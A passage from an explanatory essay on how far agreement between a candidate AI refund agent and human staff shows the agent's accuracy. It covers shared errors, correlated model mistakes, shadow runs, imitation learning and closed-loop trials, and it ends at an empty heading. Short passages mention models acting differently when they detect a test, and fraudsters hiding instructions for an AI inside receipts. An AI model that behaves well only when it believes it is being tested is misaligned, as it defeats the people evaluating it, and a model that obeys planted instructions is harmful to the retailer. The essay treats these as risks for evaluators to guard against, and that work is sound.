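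Without such an assumption, the retailer can only give a range for the agent's lead. The agent might be right on none of the 300 claims that only it approved, or on all of them. Combined with its 90 to 10 score on the others, that gives a lead between −2.2 and +3.8 percentage points. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much refused cases differ from similar accepted ones. If the retailer could justify assuming that 40% to 60% of the 300 claims were valid, the range would shrink to between +0.2 and +1.4 points. That assumption is hard to justify when decision-makers see things that aren't in the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only ranges for that situation.

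The retailer could also get the missing information by approving a random 60 of the 300 claims and seeing what comes back. This would cost at most $12,000 if no claim exceeds $200. A court couldn't run the same test as easily, because it would have to release defendants at random.

The problem remains after the agent replaces the staff. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a system that receives an outcome only when its own score leads to acceptance. Once the agent decides claims, the retailer will stop learning about the ones the agent refuses.

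### Counting the undecided cases

Suppose the examiner can't settle 100 of the 400 disagreements. Of the other 300, she decides 180 for the agent and 120 for the staff. If all the undecided claims belong to the staff, the agent's lead is

(180 − 120 − 100) / 10,000 = −0.4 percentage points.

If they all belong to the agent, it is

(180 − 120 + 100) / 10,000 = +1.6 percentage points.

The true lead on these claims must lie between the two. Reporting a lead of 0.6 points, with the undecided claims dropped, assumes that those claims would split evenly. But undecided claims are often unusual, with missing documents or conflicting evidence, and either the new agent or the incumbent might handle them better.

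Sampling error widens this range. The standard error is still about 20 claims at either end, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +2.0 points. With a non-inferiority margin of 1 point, the agent passes even if every undecided claim goes against it, but this doesn't show that it is better than the staff. To be ahead on these 10,000 claims, it would have to be right on more than 20 of the 100 undecided ones. If the examiner could settle another 50 by phoning customers, the range before sampling error would be half as wide, and the retailer can now judge whether that is worthwhile.

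### Should the incumbent get the benefit of the doubt?

Many managers would side with the staff whenever the evidence is unclear. Staff may know things that aren't in the file, and changing systems costs money and can be hard to reverse. The retailer has also dealt with the staff's mistakes for years, while the agent may make new kinds of mistakes. The mammogram study partly supports this view, because the arbiters were nearly always right when they overruled the AI.

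The staff are right on 95% of all claims, including the easy ones on which everyone agrees, but on only 160 (40%) of the 400 on which they and the agent disagree. When every claim has two possible answers and only one is right, two equally accurate systems are each right on exactly half of their disagreements, however accurate they are. People often cite the staff's overall record as a reason to side with them, but it is a reason to trust them over the agent only if the agent is less accurate, which the test is supposed to find out.

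Favouring the incumbent also does the most damage where the candidate is most useful. An arbiter has difficulty confirming a barely visible cancer, so a rule of trusting the readers when in doubt dismisses early cancers along with false alarms. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found signs of this even with two human readers. Women whose mammograms were flagged by one reader but dismissed by the panel were more likely to have cancer later than women whom neither reader had flagged.

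For the acceptance test, it seems best to record unclear claims as undecided and require the agent to pass at the bottom of the range, where every undecided claim counts against it. This gives the staff the benefit of the doubt once, openly, and the retailer can see how much this changes the result. If the examiner instead ruled for the staff on each unclear claim, the result would be 220 to 180 in their favour, and a manager reading it would conclude that the agent was worse.

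Live cases need a different rule, because someone has to act on them. When it is unclear which system is right, the operator should choose the action that would do less harm if it were wrong, regardless of which system proposed it. Paying a doubtful $20 claim may be cheaper than losing a customer, but a doubtful request to change a customer's bank details should wait for a person to check it.

Later outcomes will settle some undecided cases if someone keeps a list of them. In one mammography study, reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on most of the flagged mammograms and dismissed the flags for 1,290 women. De Vries and colleagues don't yet know how many of these women will develop cancer before their next screening, but the screening centre plans to track those cancers through its regular audits.

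## What about errors that both systems make?

The refund agent is wrong on 420 of the 10,000 claims. The staff decided 160 of these correctly, so those claims appear in the log as disagreements and reach the examiner. On the other 260 (62%), the staff made the same mistake, so those appear as agreements. Comparing the agent with the staff therefore can't reveal most of the agent's errors, however carefully the examiner works.

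Language models that check each other have much the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. When the more accurate classifier in a pair accepted a false statement, the other rejected it only about 40% of the time.

If the agent's mistakes had nothing to do with the staff's, the two would coincide on only 21 claims (4.2% × 5% × 10,000). This table compares the refund agent with an equally accurate agent of that kind and with an exact copy of the staff:

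| | Agreement rate | Both right | Both wrong | Share of agreed decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with unrelated errors | 91.2% | 9,101 | 21 | 0.2% |
| Refund agent | 96.0% | 9,340 | 260 | 2.7% |
| Exact copy of the staff | 100% | 9,500 | 500 | 5.0% |

Agreement is better evidence that a decision is right when the two sides make unrelated mistakes, but unrelated mistakes also make them agree less often. If the retailer knows that its staff are wrong on about 500 claims, and the agent disagrees with them on only 400, then the agent repeats at least about 100 of their mistakes.

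### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the output that most of the programs produce counts as correct. Some engineers also wanted to test safety-critical software by writing two versions and treating any output the versions agreed on as correct. Both methods assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

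Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

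Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

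Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Others implemented a different interpretation of an ambiguous passage about angles than the reference program did.

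Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. There were 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share was below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

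### Language models with the same wrong answers

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

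Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models worse than the one that supplied the key and understated the accuracy of better ones. A retailer that ranks several candidate agents by their agreement with staff risks the same distortion.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of how similar two systems' mistakes are, called CAPA. For yes/no decisions it is

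(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

"Observed" is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if two systems with these accuracies made unrelated mistakes. For the refund agent and the staff, CAPA is (0.960 − 0.912) / (1 − 0.912), or about 0.54. It would be 0 if their mistakes were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. The formula resembles Cohen's kappa but corrects for each side's accuracy instead of its approval rate, so the retailer can't calculate CAPA from the log alone. With more than two options, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

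Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. When the incumbent and the candidate are both language models, comparing them may therefore reveal a smaller share of their mistakes as models improve, even though better models make fewer mistakes in total.

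### Why the same errors recur

The agent and the staff may make the same error because a case is hard. A good forgery, for example, may fool both. They may also lack the same information. If the courier never uploaded the record that a parcel was lost, everyone who decides from the file will probably make the same mistake.

Written rules can have the same effect. If the returns policy misstates customers' legal rights, the agent and the staff will both refuse valid claims by following it correctly. The senior examiner may refuse them too.

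Language models also learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs as causes, but didn't test them separately.

The retailer might also train its agent on past staff decisions. About 5% of these would be wrong, and the log doesn't show which. The agent could then learn the staff's mistakes along with their good judgment, and a high agreement rate would show mainly that the training had worked. That rate would be weaker evidence of accuracy than the same rate from an agent that learned the task from the policy and independently checked cases. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, if someone writes the agent's instructions using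 examples of staff decisions.

An agent trained on the incumbent's outputs won't necessarily copy all of its mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average, and the smaller ones were about 79% accurate. After training, the larger models reached 82.5%, better than the models that had supplied the labels. But training on correct labels gave 86.3%, so the smaller models' mistakes probably lowered the larger models' accuracy. The larger models gained more when their mistakes had initially differed more from those of the smaller models.

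A retailer should therefore ask where a candidate's training data came from before it interprets the agreement rate. It should also keep the staff's decisions on the test claims out of the training data, or the agent may just reproduce them.

### Are shared errors any worse than today's?

A manager might reply that the 260 shared errors don't matter, because the staff already make them. If each costs $40, the retailer loses $10,400 whether it keeps the staff or switches to the agent. Rejecting the agent because of these errors would mean keeping staff who make 80 more errors in total than the agent does.

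This is a good argument for a like-for-like replacement, in which the agent decides the same claims, in the same numbers, with the same checks afterwards. It is weaker if the claims, their number or the checks change.

Volume often grows after a switch to an agent, because agents are cheap to run. Suppose the retailer also gives its agent 20,000 claims from outside sellers who used to handle their own refunds. At the same error rate, the shared errors rise from 260 to 780 and their cost from $10,400 to $31,200. The argument still holds if the retailer would otherwise have hired more staff for these claims, since the new staff would probably have made similar mistakes, but it fails if the sellers had been making fewer mistakes.

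Replacing many people with one agent can also turn varied errors into a repeated one. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models this with judges who each have a lasting bias. Unrelated biases average out across a group, but a shared bias does not. Suppose 20 staff members each tend to pay about $5 too much or too little, in unrelated directions. Their average bias is typically about $1.12 per claim (5/√20), or $11,200 over 10,000 claims. One agent with a $5 bias would pay $50,000 too much or too little over the same claims. If the retailer counts any amount within $10 of the staff's as a match, the agreement rate may not reveal the agent's bias, but the mean difference between the agent's amounts and the staff's would.

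Adding more copies of the agent doesn't restore the variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If a staff member wrongly refuses a customer, the customer can ask again and may reach someone who decides differently, but another copy of the agent will probably repeat the refusal.

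Companies may also remove a later check when they automate a task. The staff wrongly approve 350 claims and the agent wrongly approves 410, though the agent is more accurate overall because it wrongly refuses only 10 valid claims, compared with the staff's 150. Suppose an accounts clerk now catches 60% of wrong payments, so 140 of the staff's get through. If the retailer keeps the clerk, 164 of the agent's would get through. If it dismisses the clerk along with the staff, all 410 would. Of the 260 claims that both the staff and the agent wrongly approve, 104 would be paid with the clerk in place and all 260 without, even though the agent made the same decisions on them as the staff.

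Finally, the incumbent may never have been good enough. The retailer's staff approve half of all invalid claims, and its managers may have tolerated this only because nobody had measured it. "No worse than today" is a reasonable standard if someone has checked that today's performance is acceptable.

### Finding the shared errors

Comparing the two systems on more claims won't reveal the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies groups of AI judges, shows mathematically that the judges' scores alone can't identify an error they all make. Identifying one requires further assumptions, as in latent-class methods, or outside evidence, such as the examiner's verdicts on a random sample of the claims on which both systems agree.

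The retailer can also plant claims whose right answers it knows. It might mix 100 invented invalid claims, with altered receipts or false delivery complaints, into the ordinary stream. Staff should know that test claims exist but not which ones they are, and the payment system must block any refund on them. If the planted claims are as hard as real invalid ones, the agent and the staff will both approve about 37 of them (260/700). The 95% interval for that rate would run from about 28% to 47%.

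This method takes little examiner time, and the retailer can repeat it every month. But it tests only for mistakes that the person who wrote the planted claims thought of. If that person misreads the returns policy in the same way as the staff, the expected answers will be wrong too. The retailer also can't work out the total number of shared errors from the results alone, because they don't show how many real claims are invalid.

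Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. Both models judge two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "the parcel arrived within 30 days" and "the parcel took more than 30 days". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. On three of their datasets, typical pairs of models were wrong on 8% to 37% of what they both accepted, but the check could prove errors on only 2% to 11%. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

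Another approach is to add a third system that makes different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing a model from another company. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Shared errors depend on the accuracy of both systems as well as the similarity of their mistakes, so a less accurate model may not help even if its mistakes are less similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking whether the measured differences predict that they will fail on different cases.

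Even a large group of models can all fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), though a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. On 79 science questions, at least one model was right on every question in multiple-choice format, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often a whole group fails together.

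A vote also does not reliably pick out the model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, for 98.4% of its questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

Asking one model repeatedly can be even less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered a hard science question 50 times. In 77% of the tests, it gave the same answer at least 40 times, and in 48% of those tests, that answer was wrong.

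The retailer might learn more from a simple program that uses different evidence, such as the weight of the returned parcel. The program could be less accurate than the agent and still find errors that the agent and the staff share. Suppose it flags 500 of the 9,600 agreed decisions, and the examiner finds that 130 of those 500 are wrong. A random 500 would contain only 13 or 14 shared errors. The retailer couldn't use this result to estimate the total number of shared errors, because the program didn't choose the files at random.

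Later outcomes can also reveal shared errors, but only among claims that staff approved. In the example, all 260 shared errors are claims that both sides approved. If the warehouse inspects the returned goods and reports each invalid claim, the retailer can count the shared errors without asking the examiner to read 9,400 files. The 200 claims that both sides refused would still need a separate check.

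## Does agreement in a shadow run predict behaviour once the agent is in charge?

In the refund example so far, the agent has read a finished file and made one decision. If the claims are independent and nobody behaves differently once the agent takes over, its decisions in a shadow run are a good guide to its decisions in charge. But many agents do longer jobs, in which each step affects what comes next. In a shadow run, such an agent sees only the situations that the incumbent's actions produced.

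### One different question

Suppose the retailer wants its agent to handle whole refund conversations by chat. A customer writes that her blender arrived broken. The staff member asks for a photo, and she sends one of a cracked jug. The staff member then refunds her $40 and confirms the refund by email.

In the shadow run, the agent receives a copy of the conversation before each of the staff member's steps and proposes its own next step. At the first step, it proposes asking when the blender arrived. That question never reaches the customer, so at the second step the agent sees the photo the staff member requested and proposes a $40 refund. At the third step, it proposes much the same email as the staff member's. The log records a match on two steps out of three, and on the final result.

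If the agent had been in charge, the customer would have answered its question. Perhaps the blender came six weeks ago and the returns policy allows 30 days. The agent explains the time limit, the customer replies angrily that the jug was cracked from the start, and the agent has to decide whether the limit applies to damage in transit. It won't see a photo unless it asks for one. Staff who always start with the photo may rarely have this conversation, so the log may contain no example of it. We can't tell from the agent's two matching steps whether it would handle the conversation well.

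tianpan.co's *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* makes this argument about chat assistants in general. An answer that is slightly vaguer than the incumbent's can score just as well on its own and still make users ask a follow-up question or give up. The article describes a rollout that goes wrong within a day of a successful shadow run, but it gives no data.

### How small differences add up

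Researchers in *imitation learning*, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, have studied the same problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a copy's errors can compound, because each error may lead to situations that the expert never met. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let *T* be the number of steps and ε the share of steps on which the copy differs from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert reaches. If no step can cost more than 1, then

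extra cost ≤ *T*²ε.

For a 50-step conversation with 1% disagreement, the limit is 50² × 0.01 = 25, half the maximum possible loss for a conversation. If each disagreement caused loss only at the step where it occurred, the limit would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

The figure of 25 comes from an extreme case. In 100 conversations of 50 steps, 1% disagreement means 50 disagreements. If each one falls on the first step of a different conversation and the agent never recovers, 50 conversations go wrong for all 50 steps, which averages 25 wrong steps per conversation across all 100. If the agent instead has an independent 1% chance of differing at each step, the average is about 11, even if it never recovers.

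If steps are independent, an agent that agrees with the incumbent on 99% of steps would match it throughout about 60% of 50-step conversations (0.99⁵⁰) and differ at least once in the other 40%.

Errors can also compound when recovery is possible. A program might copy a yes/no flag from one step to the next and accidentally flip it 1% of the time. If someone corrects the flag before every step, the program averages 0.5 wrong flags in 50 steps. If it works from its own last output, one accidental flip makes every later flag wrong until a second flip reverses it. The program then averages about 9.4 wrong flags, by a formula that Ross and colleagues cite from 2006. A shadow run resembles the corrected case, because the incumbent's real step replaces the agent's proposal each time.

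### When errors compound less

The quadratic bound assumes that the damage can keep growing until the conversation ends. A refund conversation might have a ceiling instead, such as a total loss of $200 however long it lasts. Until the agent's first mismatch, the shadow run and the live conversation are identical, as long as customers treat the agent and the staff alike. Therefore:

average extra loss ≤ share of conversations with any mismatch × $200.

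If 40% of conversations contain a mismatch, the limit is $80 per conversation. That is too high to be reassuring, but the limit holds, and the retailer can calculate it from the log. The retailer should therefore report the share of conversations that match at every step, as well as the share of steps that match.

Later theory has found conditions under which an imitator doesn't need more demonstrations for longer tasks. The total penalty for a run must have a ceiling that doesn't rise with the run's length. Training must reward the imitator for giving a high probability to the expert's whole sequence of actions. The imitator must also come from a limited set of rules, for instance by using the same rule at every step. Finally, that set must include a rule that acts as the expert does. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that this last condition often fails in practice.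 For example, a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver. The refund agent has a similar handicap if it can't hear customers' phone calls.

Ross and colleagues give another improvement, which depends on where one measures disagreement. Let the agent act, and record how often the expert would have done something else *in the situations the agent reaches*. If a single different step adds at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, then

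extra cost ≤ *uT*ε.

With *u* = 2, the limit for 50 steps and 1% disagreement falls from 25 to 1. If the expert can't repair the damage, *u* can be as large as *T*, which leaves the limit at 25. Their training method, DAgger, collects this kind of data. The program acts, the expert labels the situations it reached, and the program trains again on everything collected so far. A shadow run can't measure this disagreement rate because the agent never leads the conversation.

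### Evidence from self-driving cars

Autonomous-driving researchers can measure both agreement and performance. In an *open-loop* test, they compare a model's output with what a recorded driver did. In a *closed-loop* test, usually run in a simulator, the model's own actions affect what it encounters next.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images. Among the half with the smallest steering errors, the correlation between error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in size, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Two models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large mistake during a turn, which hardly changed its average. In 12 comparisons between versions, the model with the smallest squared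 error was the best driver in only six.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test included images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off its path. The retailer could similarly insert a wrong question or a misread date into old transcripts and check whether the agent recovers.

Alternatives to squared error predicted driving quality less well on harder roads. Two of them had reached correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 in the 2018 study. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 model variants on longer routes with more complicated traffic, where the same two measures correlated with overall driving quality at only 0.22 and 0.56. A new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69. One reason they give for the poor correlations is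 that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it is a poor guide to emergencies.

Higher agreement can even accompany worse performance. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on 1,118 traffic scenarios. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Agreement with the human driver | Driving score, other cars replay their recorded paths | Driving score, other cars react |
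|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from human driving | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Rule-based, simulates its options first | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Hybrid of the two | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The learned planner predicted the human's path well, but once it was driving, its small errors built up and could take it off the road. A rule-based planner could choose a different lane from the human, lose most of its points for agreement and still drive safely. An exact replay of the human's drive agreed with it perfectly, but the replay's driving score fell to 80 when other cars reacted, presumably because a recording can't respond to them.

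The hybrid shows that agreement can have little to do with behaviour. It takes the rule-based planner's path and adjusts only the part more than two seconds ahead. The agreement score covers eight seconds of the path, but the simulator's controller uses only the first two. The adjustment doubled agreement without changing how the car drove.

Simulators have their own biases. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark used here, notes that the reacting cars follow a model similar to one of the rule-based planners, which may give that planner an unfair advantage. The rule-based planner in the table extends the same model. But it did equally well when the other cars only replayed their recorded paths, so the similarity can't explain most of its lead.

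The gap has still not closed. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tries to correct three faults that appear when a car carries out a learned plan: stalling, moving towards a likely collision, and braking or accelerating abruptly.

### Evidence from phone and computer agents

Agents that operate phones and computers face a test much like the retailer's shadow run. The agent sees a recorded screen and the steps that led to it, and gets credit if its next tap or text matches the recorded one. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents' scores on such tests with their results on AndroidWorld, where agents carry out tasks on a working phone system. A company choosing between two of these agents by agreement would have picked the one that did far worse on live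 tasks. That agent matched 56.7% of recorded steps but completed only 13% of the live tasks, while the other matched 54.5% and completed 52%.

Step matching can also be too harsh, because it penalises good alternatives to the recorded step, as Yang, Wu and colleagues note in *GUI-Libra* (2026). According to *UItron* (2025), one failed step in an offline test fails the whole task, while a live agent can explore and correct itself. An agent's live success can therefore be much higher or much lower than its matching rate suggests.

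Some evidence supports step matching. *OpenCUA* (2025) found a clear positive relation between offline step accuracy and live success when agents had at most 15 steps per task. Its test accepts more than one action at a step, which removes some of the unfairness that Yang and colleagues describe. A 15-step limit also leaves less room for recovery, which offline tests can't measure. For the retailer, this suggests that step agreement is more informative for short exchanges, and when the test counts every acceptable next step as a match.

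Keeping the agent's own history also helps a test predict live success. In an ordinary test, the agent reads a history of someone else's steps without the reasoning behind them. In Qu and colleagues' variant, whenever the agent's step matches the recording, its own action and reasoning go into the history for the next step. When it doesn't match, the test uses the recorded step instead. *UI-S1* (2025) reports that a measure keeping the agent's own history explained 93% of the variation in live success between models, compared with 47% for ordinary step matching. These figures show how well a test ranks the models compared, and don't give the live success rate of a new one. The screens in Qu and colleagues' variant still follow the recorded path, and the researchers say the variant can't replace a full live test.

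### Blocked tools and leaks

An agent that handles refund conversations has to use the payment system, the order database and the courier's website. In a shadow run, someone has to block or fake every call that would change something, and this affects what the agent does next. If a blocked payment call returns an error, the agent may apologise and offer a voucher, which it would never have done if the payment had worked. If a faked call always returns "paid", the agent never encounters an expired card or a duplicate payment.

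Vidra and colleagues simulate every tool in their benchmark, with failure rates built into the simulator, and acknowledge that their results can't show how robust live tool calls would be. Lonkar adds that a candidate can pass a benchmark and still fail under production load. A copy of the retailer's records that the agent can change is better than a fake reply, but it can't reproduce how the bank or the customer would behave.

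The isolation can also fail. Some requests look like lookups but have side effects, such as an identity check that texts the customer a code. If the agent saves notes where staff can read them, staff decisions are no longer independent of the agent.

Information can also leak in the other direction, which may be harder to notice because it makes the results look better. Suppose the agent works on each claim a minute after the staff member. By then the order record may already show "refunded $40", and the agent can match the staff almost perfectly without judging the claim. To prevent this, the software should save a copy of all the records when the claim arrives and give the agent only that copy. An unusually high agreement rate is a good reason to check the timestamps.

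To keep the agent from acting on the outside world during a test run, the retailer should deny the agent's account permission to make payments or send messages, and also block such requests at the network. The retailer shouldn't rely on telling the agent that the run is only a test.

Some models also behave differently when they take a situation to be a test, so if an agent can tell that it is in a shadow run, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave once it is in charge.

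### Customers and fraudsters who adapt

During a shadow run, customers deal only with staff, so they can't learn how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent refuses one kind of forged receipt 90% of the time, and its answer varies from one attempt to the next. If each forgery arrives once, the shadow run shows a 90% success rate. Once the agent is in charge, a fraudster who submits the same receipt in 20 separate chats has an 88% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9²⁰), and can then reuse whatever wording worked.

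New kinds of attack may also appear. Nobody has a reason to hide instructions for an AI in the background of a receipt while people are reading the claims, so the shadow log probably contains no examples. Testers can write their own examples, but these will cover only the tricks the testers think of.

Honest customers may change their behaviour as well. They may write shorter messages to a machine, leave out details they would have told a person, or ask for a human as soon as they get an unwelcome answer. If many do, the agent will have less information than it had in the shadow run, and its accuracy could fall even though the agent has not changed.

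### What the logs can still show

*Off-policy evaluation* uses logs of an old system's actions to estimate how a new system would have performed. It works when the old system sometimes did what the new one would do.

Suppose the retailer has a log of 10,000 chats. Staff asked for a photo first in 9,000 and for the delivery date first in 1,000, and the order was random. The agent always asks for the date first. If staff settled 90% of the photo-first chats in one session but only 82% of the date-first chats, the agent's opening question probably makes conversations longer. The retailer can learn this from the log without exposing customers to the agent.

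The basic method weights each logged conversation as a whole. For each step, it divides the probability that the agent would take the logged action by the probability that the staff would take it, and the weight is the product of these ratios. The estimate for the agent is the average of weight times outcome over all the logged conversations. If only the first question matters, each conversation that started with the date gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the others get zero.

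The 82% describes the agent's opening question followed by the staff's handling of the rest. To evaluate the agent's handling of a whole conversation, the retailer can use only conversations in which staff took the agent's preferred action at every step. If staff do so 90% of the time at each of 50 steps, only 0.5% of conversations qualify, or about 52 of the 10,000, each with a weight of about 194. Even if the retailer simply took the success rate in those 52 conversations, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Aich and colleagues also note that these estimates vary too much in complex settings.

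The method also requires *overlap*, meaning that the incumbent must have had some chance of taking every action the candidate would take. If a rule-based incumbent always asks for the photo first, its log contains no evidence about starting with the date, however many chats it records. The unknown outcomes of refused claims, described earlier, are another example. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between offline scores and live success, but it holds only if the recorded data cover the situations the agent reaches. They also found that penalising an agent during training for moving away from a reference model made its offline scores better predictors of live success. However, an agent that stays close to the incumbent's behaviour is easier to assess from logs but has less room to improve on it.

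Even with overlap, the comparison can mislead. If staff ask for the date when a customer seems to be hiding something, the 1,000 chats will contain a higher share of invalid claims than the rest, and the question will seem to cause the longer conversations. The retailer can fix this by having software choose the opening question at random in some of the staff's chats for a month, while staff still handle the customers. In those chats, the choice of question won't depend on how the customer seems.

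### A limited trial with real effects

Only a closed-loop trial can show how customers answer the agent's own questions, what the agent does when a real payment fails, and whether it recovers from its own mistakes. Before involving customers, the retailer can run such a trial with a simulated one. tianpan.co suggests having a language model play the user, starting from a real conversation and continuing for several turns after each system's reply. This can show whether the agent takes longer to settle claims or asks needless questions. But a simulated customer may be more patient and clearer than a real one, and if the same model plays both parts, misunderstandings may be rarer than they would be with real customers. The traffic simulator had a similar problem, because its cars drove much like one of the planners under test.

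A trial with customers should limit the damage in advance. The retailer might give the agent 1,000 randomly chosen chats and cap each refund at $40, so that wrong refunds could cost at most $40,000. It would then compare these chats with 1,000 similar ones handled by staff, recording how many claims each side settled, how many customers came back about the same problem, and how often someone had to take over.

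Such a trial measures what the retailer cares about, but less precisely than a shadow run. If staff and agent each settle about 90% of chats, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. A shadow run on 1,000 claims with 4% disagreement would measure a difference in accuracy to within about 1.2 points, because both sides decide the same claims. It makes sense to use the shadow run to reject agents that judge claims badly, and to save the live chats for what the shadow run can't measure. Lonkar likewise treats a statistical comparison and a limited live trial as separate requirements, and warns that a live trial can't repair an invalid comparison.

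A short trial may also end before anyone has learned to exploit the agent. The retailer could permanently leave a small random share of chats with staff, so it can see if the agent's results get worse while the staff's don't.

The trial also provides the disagreement rate that the shadow run lacked. Staff can read a sample of the agent's own conversations and mark each step where they would have acted differently. Suppose they mark 1% of steps and find that no single step would have cost more than $5 to put right if they had taken over immediately afterwards. If conversations last 50 steps, Ross and colleagues' second formula implies that the agent costs at most $5 × 50 × 0.01 = $2.50 more per conversation than the staff.

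## Which rare or severe failures can a high agreement rate hide?

An agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose each wrong decision in the refund example costs the retailer $100. The 160 claims that only the agent got wrong then cost $16,000, and the 240 that only the staff got wrong cost $24,000, so switching to the agent saves $8,000. But suppose two of the 160 were $400,000 payouts to fraudsters. The agent's mistakes then cost 158 × $100 + 2 × $400,000, or $815,800, and switching to the agent loses the retailer $791,800. The agreement rate is still 96%, and the agent is still 0.8 points more accurate than the staff.

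Language models with the same error rate can also differ in how bad their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 models on 10,000 factual questions, some of them traps, and rated the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time. Among the more serious errors, the number of errors fell with each extra point of severity by a factor of about 13 for Ministral but only 4.5 for DeepSeek. These figures are rough, since the models' ranking on this measure changed almost completely when Wang merged the scale's nine levels into five.

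The examiner will see the two $400,000 payouts because they appear in the log as disagreements, but a rarer failure might not appear in the test at all.

### What a test without failures can rule out

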